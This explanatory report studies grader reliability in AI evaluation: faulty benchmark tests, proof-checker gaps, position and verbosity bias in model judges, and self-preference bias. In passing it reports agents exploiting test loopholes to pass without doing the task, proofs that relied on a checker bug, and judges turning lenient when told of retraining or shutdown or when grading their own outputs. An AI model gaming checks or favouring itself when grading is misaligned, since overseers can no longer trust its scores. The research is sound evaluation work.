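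Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 kept failing, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If none of the other 362 tasks had any faults, the overall share would be 16.4%, still more than the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's page about the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labeled "Flawed". OpenAI also stood to gain from finding that its model's failures were caused by faulty tests, but it published the two cases above in enough detail for anyone to check them.

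OpenAI's other reason for giving up the benchmark was that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. This made the strict tests more misleading, because when a test requires something the description leaves out, a model that remembers the original fix can pass while an equally capable model that has never seen it fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. When OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each reproduced details of some original fixes.

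OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the advice after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these in depth, and after a researcher reviewed their findings, 200 tasks counted as broken. In a separate human review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 counted as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the counts exclude any faults in those tasks.

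Anthropic describes a similar mistake in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work such as building an operating system's core from its source code. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for the file in one particular place, an agent can write a working script and still fail. Anthropic says the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. If a strong model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, Anthropic first suspects that the task is broken. It also recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove that the task can be done. But such a solution wouldn't have exposed the fault in the type-hint task, because the original fix contains a function called "get_annotation" and passes.

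A fuller description wouldn't have helped in the flight-booking task either, where the grader failed Claude Opus 4.5 for using a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic, which was judging its own model, considers the result better for the customer, but an airline might disagree. Whether the grader made a mistake depends on whether the task was meant to measure service to the customer or compliance with the airline's intent, and no rule in the grader could have settled that.

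### Patches that pass the tests and fall short

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it into main means accepting it. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and they reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. Most of the patches had passed the tests, and the reviewers weren't told whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

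Reviewers sometimes turn down good patches, so METR mixed in 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

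The adjustment is reasonable but rough. A maintainer might have recognised an old patch from their own project, which would raise the human baseline and make the AI patches look worse. The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after comments. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

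Only some of the rejected half were false positives in the strict sense. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests were wrong to pass those. They rejected others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards, which the tests weren't designed to measure. Those faults still matter to anyone who wants to know how much work an agent can save a developer.

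The tests also overstated some models' abilities more than others'. GPT-5's patches had substantially more quality problems than those of the Anthropic models. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model completes successfully half the time. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 when success was judged by the tests (39 minutes against 35), but behind when it was judged by the maintainers (two minutes against four). These estimates are too uncertain to rank the two models. METR is confident only that the tests overstate what all the models could do.

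One of METR's results seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task. The sample is small and not random, which may explain part of the difference. Also, OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers looked for correct solutions that the tests had rejected. Overly strict tests may have had few correct solutions to reject, because a model's solutions to a task that is hard for it are probably mostly wrong.

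Several studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey confirm that wrong programs can pass tests. When researchers gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. In another study, a deliberate search for loopholes found patches known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled. Agents sometimes find such gaps on their own and pass the tests without doing the task.

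Adding tests can catch wrong programs that the original tests passed, but the new tests can also reject correct ones. On a second programming benchmark, extended tests rejected some programs that the original tests had passed, but inspection found that only about half of those programs were wrong. When a language model wrote tests to close the loopholes in SWE-bench Verified and similar tasks, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Lenient tests may also be harder to spot than strict ones, at least for AI reviewers. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers picked lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents did so in 4.1%.

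Gupta and Joshi conclude that answer checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers, while software tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. The claim about answer checkers is well supported. The claim about software tests is less clear, because OpenAI found many tests that were too strict, and most of the evidence for leniency comes from people who were looking for wrong programs that pass. The same tests can also be too strict about a function's name and too lenient about what the function does.

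### Proof checkers

The strongest code graders check formal proofs. Lean, the best-known system for this, is a programming language in which people write both a mathematical statement and its proof as code. A core program called the kernel then checks that the proof follows from the rules of logic. The kernel doesn't compare the proof with a reference, so an unusual proof passes as easily as a standard one. It rejects any proof with a logical gap, even one persuasive enough that a human or model judge might accept it.

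The kernel's guarantee covers only the statement as it appears in Lean. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that someone still has to confirm that this statement means what its author intended. Someone translating ordinary mathematics into Lean can make small mistakes, such as leaving out the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula with a subtraction can change its meaning without warning. An earlier version of one benchmark problem had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel correctly accepted a trivial proof.

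Sometimes the original problem is already wrong. One benchmark problem is to prove that the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy come from the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. For n = 1, the formula gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The problem's author had swapped x and u. With u + x√3 on the left, the formula gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16. An honest prover could not have solved the problem as written and would have scored lower as a result.

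Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their copies, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings. In 398 cases, software proved that something was wrong, for example by finding numbers for which the supposed theorem is false. The 4,833 total isn't an error count, because many findings are only warnings about possible faults and some problems appear in several copies. The researchers also corrected faulty statements in a subset of problems and found that the faults had raised some reported scores and lowered others.

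The software around the kernel can also fail. Before version 4.20.0, a bug let Lean report success for a proof that the kernel hadn't properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on that bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and the Lean community has released a stricter checker that accepts only a conservative set of basic assumptions.

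Even a stricter tool can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended one, so someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean has to compare them. This usually takes far less work than checking a long proof. Letting software do the translation is risky. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that automatically translates answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, even though their proofs had passed the checker.

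### Whether a model judge would have done better

These audits found faults in the tasks they examined, but most didn't test whether a model judge would have graded the same work more accurately. A judge might have accepted 45° for π/4, but it might also have accepted a patch that looks right and doesn't work. If it relied on the same faulty reference answer, it would have repeated the checker's mistake.

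Comparing code graders with model judges requires running both on the same outputs and having an answer key for each output. The few such comparisons have mixed results. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 answers on which a popular checker and o3 disagreed about whether the answer matched the reference. According to human labels, o3 was right in 94% of them. These cases don't reveal either grader's overall error rate, because they exclude all the answers that both graded wrongly. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a code grader failed 10.4% of right answers to a set of 500 competition problems and passed no wrong ones, while a model judge failed 16.2% of the right answers and passed 33.6% of the wrong ones.

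## Experiments that test model judges against known answers

Researchers can use an answer key to measure how often a model judge is wrong, and an experiment to help find out why. They take items whose right verdict they know, change one feature that should not matter, such as the order of two answers, and run the judge on both versions. Because the quality of the answers stays the same, a consistent change in the verdicts must come from that feature. If a judge prefers answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first, researchers can tell without a key that at least one verdict is wrong. They need the key to catch cases where the judge gives the same wrong verdict both times.

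### The biases named in 2023

Zheng and colleagues ran early tests of this kind on models that are long outdated. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also named several biases that researchers still test for.

In a test of position bias, judges compared two GPT-3.5 answers to each question in both orders. GPT-4 chose the same answer in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46%, and the first version of Claude for 24%. Claude picked whichever answer came first in 75% of pairs. The test was hard because the answers were so alike that people might not have been able to choose between them either. Renaming the assistants in the prompt raised Claude's consistency to 56%, so part of its bias was towards the name "Assistant A".

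Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. They also looked for what they called self-enhancement bias, a judge's preference for its own answers. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude gave itself a 25% higher win rate, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The data were too limited to establish whether the judges had this bias.

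GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, including one to an elementary question it could solve when asked separately. The answers it was grading had misled it. When the prompt included a reference answer, failures dropped to three.

### Code reviewers that reject correct work

In more recent tests of code review, most judges catch nearly all the faulty code but also reject a lot of correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on modules written in Verilog, a language for describing chip designs. The benchmark has 114 designs, each with a correct module and a faulty one, and simulation confirmed which was which. Most of the faults were real mistakes by code-writing models. The judge read the specification and one module and, without running the module, had to say whether it was correct.

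The 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and all but one passed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. The last column of the table below shows the observed pass rate, calculated with the earlier formula, for a hypothetical code-writing model that gets 80% of its modules right.

| Judge | Faulty modules passed | Correct modules failed | Score for a model that is right 80% of the time |
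|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 33% |

GPT-4.1 misses almost no faults, yet it would give this model less than half its true score. It would also shrink a true gap of ten points between two models to about four. The models would still rank in the right order if GPT-4.1 made the same errors on every model's code, but its errors may well depend on how the code is written. Mahmud found that judges rejected correct modules because they misapplied the rules of Verilog, added requirements that weren't in the specification, or treated legal constructs from a newer version of the language as errors. A model that often uses those constructs would lose points for correct work.

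A judge that rejects most of what it reads will catch most faults, sometimes for the wrong reason. Mahmud therefore had model judges check the explanations, and a human reviewed any they marked false. Across all 12 models, 94% of correct rejections named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them.

Some apparent false rejections come from errors in the answer key. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated a study by Jin and Chen, which found that judges rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag ran six newer models on the same short Python programs and on Java versions of some of them, and checked the labels. In one of the three Python benchmarks, the released tests defined their checks but never ran them, so the original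 verification step had passed every program that loaded, including 252 labelled as buggy.

| False negative rate | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's average | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, after auditing the labels with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, after also examining the rejected programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

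The last row reflects a search for bugs in the "correct" programs that judges had rejected. Many had bugs, some of which appeared only with very large numbers. One round of this search confirmed 39 cases, and in 29 of them a judge that rejected the program had named the defect. The corrected figures are probably a little too favourable, because Farrag looked mainly at rejected programs and was unlikely to find bugs that every judge had missed. Counting programs as correct if they fail only at a numeric limit gives 5.0% and 8.7%. With either prompt, the judges passed only about 1% of buggy programs.

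Wrong labels could explain some of the rejections in Mahmud's benchmark too. The one module that all 12 models got wrong had a specification that didn't match its reference. But wrong labels can't explain a false negative rate of 59%, since Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 98% of the modules labeled correct and still caught nearly all the faulty ones.

Judges can also be too harsh when they give a score instead of a verdict. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 1,632 programs from 0 to 5 using three methods. The true average was 2.94, and the judges' averages ranged from 1.39 to 2.36. The judges were better at ranking the programs, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.49 (1 is a perfect match).

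Model judges can also be too lenient. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B passed every research proposal that experts considered sound, but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but passed only 74.4% of the sound ones. The same model marked 41% of correct Verilog modules as wrong. An evaluator can't assume that error rates measured on one task, or with one prompt, will hold for another.

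### Telling the judge what is at stake

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when told what will happen to the model they are judging. The researchers collected 1,520 replies, which were either safe and helpful, subtly harmful, plain refusals or openly harmful. The prompts came from MT-Bench and two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard. Three open-weight judges marked each reply as safe or unsafe under four conditions.

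In the baseline condition, the system prompt described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. The other three conditions added a notice about the purpose of the evaluation. One notice said that models with consistently low scores would have to be retrained, another that they would be permanently shut down, and the third that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users. The judge evaluated the same replies in all four conditions. The effect of the notices was clearest in its judgments of the subtly harmful HarmBench replies.

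| Share marked unsafe | No notice | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, give 72 combinations of judge, kind of reply and notice. Gupta and colleagues report that the judge became no stricter in 58 of them, but their detailed tables show 56, made up of 46 where the share marked unsafe fell and ten where it stayed the same. The share rose in the other 16. On either count, judges became more lenient more often than they became stricter, but most of the drops were on HarmBench, where the share fell in 30 of 36 combinations and by an average of 2.7 percentage points across all 36. On WildGuard it fell in 16 and rose in 13, and the average drop was only half a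 point. The count excludes MT-Bench, where the judges mostly became more lenient towards subtly flawed replies but stricter towards refusals.

The paper's significance test wrongly treats the 72 combinations as independent. All three notices are compared with the same baseline run, so a judge that happened to be strict in that run would look lenient under all three. Leniency also didn't always make the judges less accurate. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly marked 10% of the safe HarmBench replies as unsafe with no notice, and 7.3% with each of the three notices.

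It is also unclear whether the stakes caused the change. Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment notice to make judges stricter, since a harmful model would then reach more people, but it made them about as lenient as the threats did. The researchers suggest that training may have made the models generally inclined to avoid conflict. A simpler possibility is that any official-sounding notice has this effect. The experiment didn't include a neutral notice of similar length, which would have tested this.

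DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a keyword search found no mention of the stakes in any of 4,560 judgments. Gupta and colleagues conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would be expected somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful content, so a count of zero may mean that the search failed. All three judges are also fairly old, and the study didn't test the leading proprietary models.

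### Showing the judge other agents' opinions

When several AI agents work on a question together, the judge may see their discussion as well as the final answer. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separates the discussion's effect on the answer from its effect on the judge. A model answered a question, read the opinions of six invented people, and answered again. The six were all right, all wrong or evenly split. Judges then rated each revised answer twice on a scale from 1 to 5, once with the opinions visible and once without.

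The opinions changed the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, an automatic measure of how far answers supported a chosen wrong claim rose from 14% to 33% when all six people supported it. The opinions also changed the ratings that judges gave to identical answers, but not in the same direction for every judge. Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when the six people were all right and lower ones when they were all wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed. The analysis doesn't record whether the rated answer agreed with the opinions, so it's unclear whether a judge was following them or reacting against them. Averaging the ratings from a panel of such judges could hide these shifts, because they would partly cancel out.

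The four small open-weight judges were poor raters even without the opinions. Their agreement with each other was only 0.235 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. They scored correct answers 3.91 on average and wrong answers 2.32. When they were shown the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. These judges could check an answer against a key fairly well but often didn't know the correct answer themselves.

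### Replacing the judge and asking it again

According to the table of Verilog judges, switching the judge from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 would raise the imagined model's score from 33% to 58% even though its code stayed the same. A benchmark that changes its judge therefore has to regrade the old outputs before comparing them with new ones.

A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four datasets. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a statistically reliable gain after correction for multiple tests, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. On PandaLM, a broader set, the largest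 Qwen3 was about as accurate as a Qwen3 one-nineteenth its size. When two judges from other companies were included, no single judge was the most accurate on all four datasets.

The more accurate judges were less biased, but still showed some bias. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts and 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's. If a judge with the 14.7% rate compared two equally good models, and every changed verdict favoured whichever answer came first, a model whose answers always came first would win about 57% of the comparisons.

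Asking the same judge again doesn't improve accuracy much. Mahmud had three judges review each Verilog module five times, with some randomness in their output, and each judge's five verdicts all matched on 93% to 94% of the modules. Taking the majority verdict left accuracy the same or slightly lower. Yang and colleagues found that five votes from the smallest Qwen3 raised its accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it usually repeated its mistakes.

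Wang and colleagues found that judges which plan their work and use tools scored individual programs less consistently across runs than judges given simple prompts, although the totals over a whole benchmark changed little.

### Rules and judges on the same answers

Few studies run code graders and model judges on the same answers with a reliable answer key. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) does so with programs that language models wrote to simulate a process, such as the handling of loan applications. Users ask these programs what would have happened if something had been different, and a grader decides whether to trust each answer. The right answers came from reference simulators that the researchers wrote and checked separately.

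The simplest code check runs the program on past records and passes it if it reproduces what happened. In one set of records, every applicant took one day to complete a form. A program ignored the recorded times and always assumed one day, so it passed. But when it was used to predict what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, its answer was a day late. A second code check, called Vouch, also tests how the program responds to the kind of change being asked about. In this case, it gives another applicant a longer completion time and checks that the output changes.

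The table covers 6,352 answers from programs written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For each set of records, the model judge in the last row read each program once and gave a single verdict on all the program's answers about those records.

| Grader | Wrong answers passed, out of 277 | Right answers rejected, out of 6,075 |
|---|---|---|
| Check against past records | 207 | 277 |
| Vouch | 5 | 430 |
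| Claude Haiku judging the program | 160 | about 1,380 |

Haiku did much better when it was also given the question and the answer. On a sample of 2,028 answers, it passed ten wrong ones and Vouch passed three. When Abdul-Muumin and colleagues made Haiku accept as many answers as Vouch did, it passed 20 wrong ones. Another version of the judge could run the program, but did so for only 42% of the answers. Haiku had written some of these programs, so a preference for its own work may have added to its errors. A judge built on Claude Sonnet passed no wrong answers in a sample of 101, but neither did Vouch, and the sample contained at most four wrong answers.

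So a well-chosen code check beat the Haiku judges, but the Haiku judge that was shown each answer seems to have been far better than the simple code check. What the grader examined mattered more than whether it was code or a model. Vouch also has drawbacks. The researchers had to write tests for each kind of change, and Vouch rejects answers it can't check. When they changed the process rules by adding one worker, every program failed the check against past records, so Vouch accepted no answers, although just over half were right. An alternative check accepted an answer only if it matched one that Haiku had worked out from the written rules. It accepted answers to 47% of the questions, and none of those were wrong.

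### Judging research proposals

The best current judges do well when the question has a definite answer that they can find by reading. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 97% of Verilog modules correctly, and in Farrag's study 93% of the fixes that judges proposed for buggy programs passed the tests. Judges are less dependable when assessing quality. The models that Wang and colleagues tested could barely tell excellent working code from mediocre working code, and rules that measure similarity to a reference program did better. That result may overstate the rules' advantage, because the benchmark's worse programs are altered versions of good ones, which makes similarity to an original a useful clue.

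Research proposals are harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The answer key therefore records preferences that experts largely share, but the preferred proposal might not be the better one.

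The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the answer key on 60% of the pairs. The others ranged from about 41% upwards, and none was clearly better or worse than guessing, which usually scores between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to familiar causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the probability that a model assigned to its preferred proposal by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to focus on that. When the question was removed, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

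### How high agreement can hide a bias

A judge's agreement with the answer key depends on what share of the items are correct. GPT-4.1 agreed with the key on 70% of the Verilog modules, half of which were correct. With the same error rates, agreement would have been 92% if only a tenth of the modules had been correct, because GPT-4.1 mostly erred by rejecting correct modules and there would have been few of them. If 80% had been correct, agreement would have been 53%. A judge that agrees with the key on most of a weak model's output can therefore be nearly useless for grading a strong model.

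High agreement can also hide error rates that differ between models and distort their rankings. Suppose two models each get 80% of their programs right. A judge passes 3% of the wrong programs from both, but fails 2% of the first model's right programs and 8% of the second's. The judge agrees with the answer key on about 95% of the programs, yet it scores the first model at 79.0% and the second at 74.2%.

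## Experiments on judges grading models from their own developer

Experiments on self-preference bias test whether a judge treats an output differently because the judge itself wrote it, and experiments on family bias do the same for outputs from its developer's other models. Raw verdicts aren't enough to show either bias, because a judge's verdicts and error rates can differ between two models for reasons unrelated to who made them. For example, if GPT-5 prefers its own program to one by a much weaker model, its program is probably better. A judge that passes its own mistakes may be lenient towards every model, or the mistakes may be hard for any judge to spot.

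Researchers address this problem in several ways. Some use tasks where code has already identified the wrong outputs, and count only the judge's mistakes. Others replace the judge's answer with an equally wrong one, adjust for human ratings, or compare only answers of about the same quality.

### How often judges pass their own failures

Pombal and colleagues had 12 models from five developers do the same tasks and then grade their own and one another's outputs. The tasks came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that code can check, and LiveCodeBench, from which they used 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. Code determined the correct grades for both. The judge saw one criterion at a time and said whether the output met it. On LiveCodeBench, this meant reading a program and saying whether it would pass a particular test.

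The analysis covers only criteria that an output failed, so every pass is a false positive. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues calculated an overestimation ratio:

ratio = false positive rate on the judge's own outputs / average false positive rate on unrelated models' outputs

Suppose a judge's own outputs fail ten criteria and the judge wrongly passes four of those failures, a rate of 40%. It also wrongly passes 3 of 20 failures by one unrelated model (15%) and 5 of 20 by another (25%), an average of 20%. Its ratio is 40 / 20 = 2. A judge that passed 80% of every model's failures would be a bad grader, but its ratio would be 1 because it doesn't favour itself. The average excludes models from the judge's own family, because a bias towards them would raise the average and hide the judge's bias towards itself.

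The table shows seven of the 12 judges on LiveCodeBench. The family ratio uses outputs from the developer's other models instead of the judge's own.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Own ratio | Family ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 11.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 8.95 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 1.62 |
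| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.18 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high partly because it passed so few of the unrelated models' failures. A judge that passed 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of unrelated models' would have the same ratio but would hardly change anyone's score. The ratio can also understate a large bias in a lenient judge. Llama 4 Maverick passed 58% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.73 even if it had passed all of its own. Its two rates differed by 20 percentage points, compared with 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

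GPT-5's gap is 36 points, so its bias is large by either measure. The effect on its overall score is much smaller because it failed only 337 tests. Wrongly passing 128 of them raises its pass rate by a little over two percentage points, while its false positives raise unrelated models' scores by less than half a point on average. The difference could still decide a close contest between two leading models.

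On IFEval the ratios were much closer to 1, ranging from 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.47 for GPT-5. Only those of Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen3 235B (1.30) were clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio is based on only seven wrong passes out of 32, so it could easily be due to chance. Setting the reasoning effort explicitly raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy as a judge from 84% to about 92%, but its ratio also rose, to between 1.55 and 1.63.

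### Whether GPT-5's mistakes are just harder to see

GPT-5 was the best programmer of the 12, so its few failures may have been subtle enough to fool most judges. Pombal and colleagues tested this by grouping programs according to how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 among the programs hardest to judge, 7 among easier ones, and 0 among the easiest, where it had few failures. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6 to about 1 among the hardest programs, so difficulty could explain much of its apparent bias.

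The researchers also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own failures 5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7 times as often as GPT-oss-120B's and 12 times as often as Qwen3 235B's. This comparison is stricter, but two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and one may be easier to spot than the other.

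Other results in the paper suggest that difficulty accounts for part of GPT-5's ratio. The family ratios imply that GPT-oss-120B passed about 30% of GPT-5's failures and 20% of its own, while GPT-5 passed 38% of its own and about 22% of GPT-oss-120B's. Both OpenAI judges were more lenient towards GPT-5's failures, as would be expected if those were harder to spot. The two judges differ from the others in being more lenient towards OpenAI's models in general.

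Results from a panel of five judges, one from each developer, support the same conclusion. When the panel decided by majority vote, the ratio for GPT-5's outputs fell from 20 to 4.2, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.78 to 1.29. GPT-5 had only one vote in five, so the panel could pass one of GPT-5's failed outputs only if at least two judges from other companies voted to pass it. The ratio for Gemma 3 27B, a much weaker programmer, was 0.41 with the panel, which suggests that its failures were easy to spot. Pombal and colleagues attribute part of the bias that remains after voting to mistakes that the judges share. On IFEval, the panel did not clearly change any member's ratio.

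The published margins of error are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if each test were independent. LiveCodeBench has about 32 tests per problem, and a judge that mistakes an incorrect program for a correct one is likely to pass it on many of the tests it fails. GPT-5's 128 wrong passes may therefore come from a small number of programs.

Pombal and colleagues also tested pairwise comparison, direct scoring and rubrics on IFEval, using only the nine open-weight judges to save money. Self-preference was considerably stronger with pairwise comparison than with the other two methods, which were about equal. The researchers suggest that a judge may identify its own answer more easily when it is shown next to another model's.

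### HealthBench, where no answer key exists

Evaluators mostly use model judges where code can't check the output, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the experiment on HealthBench. Its test cases are medical conversations, and a judge marks the assistant's last reply against criteria people wrote for that conversation. Some criteria cover medical accuracy or completeness, and others cover whether the assistant communicated well or took account of the user's situation. Each criterion has a weight, which the judge doesn't see.

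The researchers had no answer key, so they used the majority vote of five large judges, one from each developer. They compared each judge's score for a model with the panel's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all 12 models to remove general leniency. The remainder is the bonus or penalty the judge gives that particular model. Gemma 3 4B gave itself a bonus of 10.9 points out of 100, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5. Gemma 3 12B gave itself a penalty of 2.1 points, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself almost no bonus or penalty.

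Only part of Gemma 3 4B's bonus is self-preference. It was the least accurate of the 12 judges, and a poor judge shrinks the gaps between models, which raises the scores of weak models such as Gemma 3 4B and lowers those of strong ones. Consistent with this, it lowered the score of GPT-5, the strongest model, by 12.5 points. But shrinkage would have raised the two Llama models even more, since they scored lowest, and Gemma 3 4B raised them by less than two points each while raising the larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8. GPT-5's bonus is harder to explain by shrinkage, which would have lowered its score.

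GPT-5 was 1.54 times as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models, when measured against the panel. The ratios were slightly below 1 for both Claude models, and 0.71 and 0.80 for the Llama models. The panel may hide some bias because it included GPT-oss-120B. When the researchers removed each judge's family from the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

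Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about most other themes, though the estimate for communication is very uncertain. It was also slightly stronger on negative criteria, which subtract points.

### Replacing the judge's answer with another wrong one

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that many earlier studies mistook confusion for self-preference. Those studies looked at questions the judge had answered wrongly and another model correctly, and counted any vote for the judge's own answer as bias. But a judge that couldn't solve a question may also be unable to tell which answer is right. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half the time without favouring itself.

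The remedy is to keep the question and the right answer but replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The difference between the two results shows how much the judge favours its own answer:

excess = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer

On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54%, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33% and other models' about 38%, so its apparent bias disappears.

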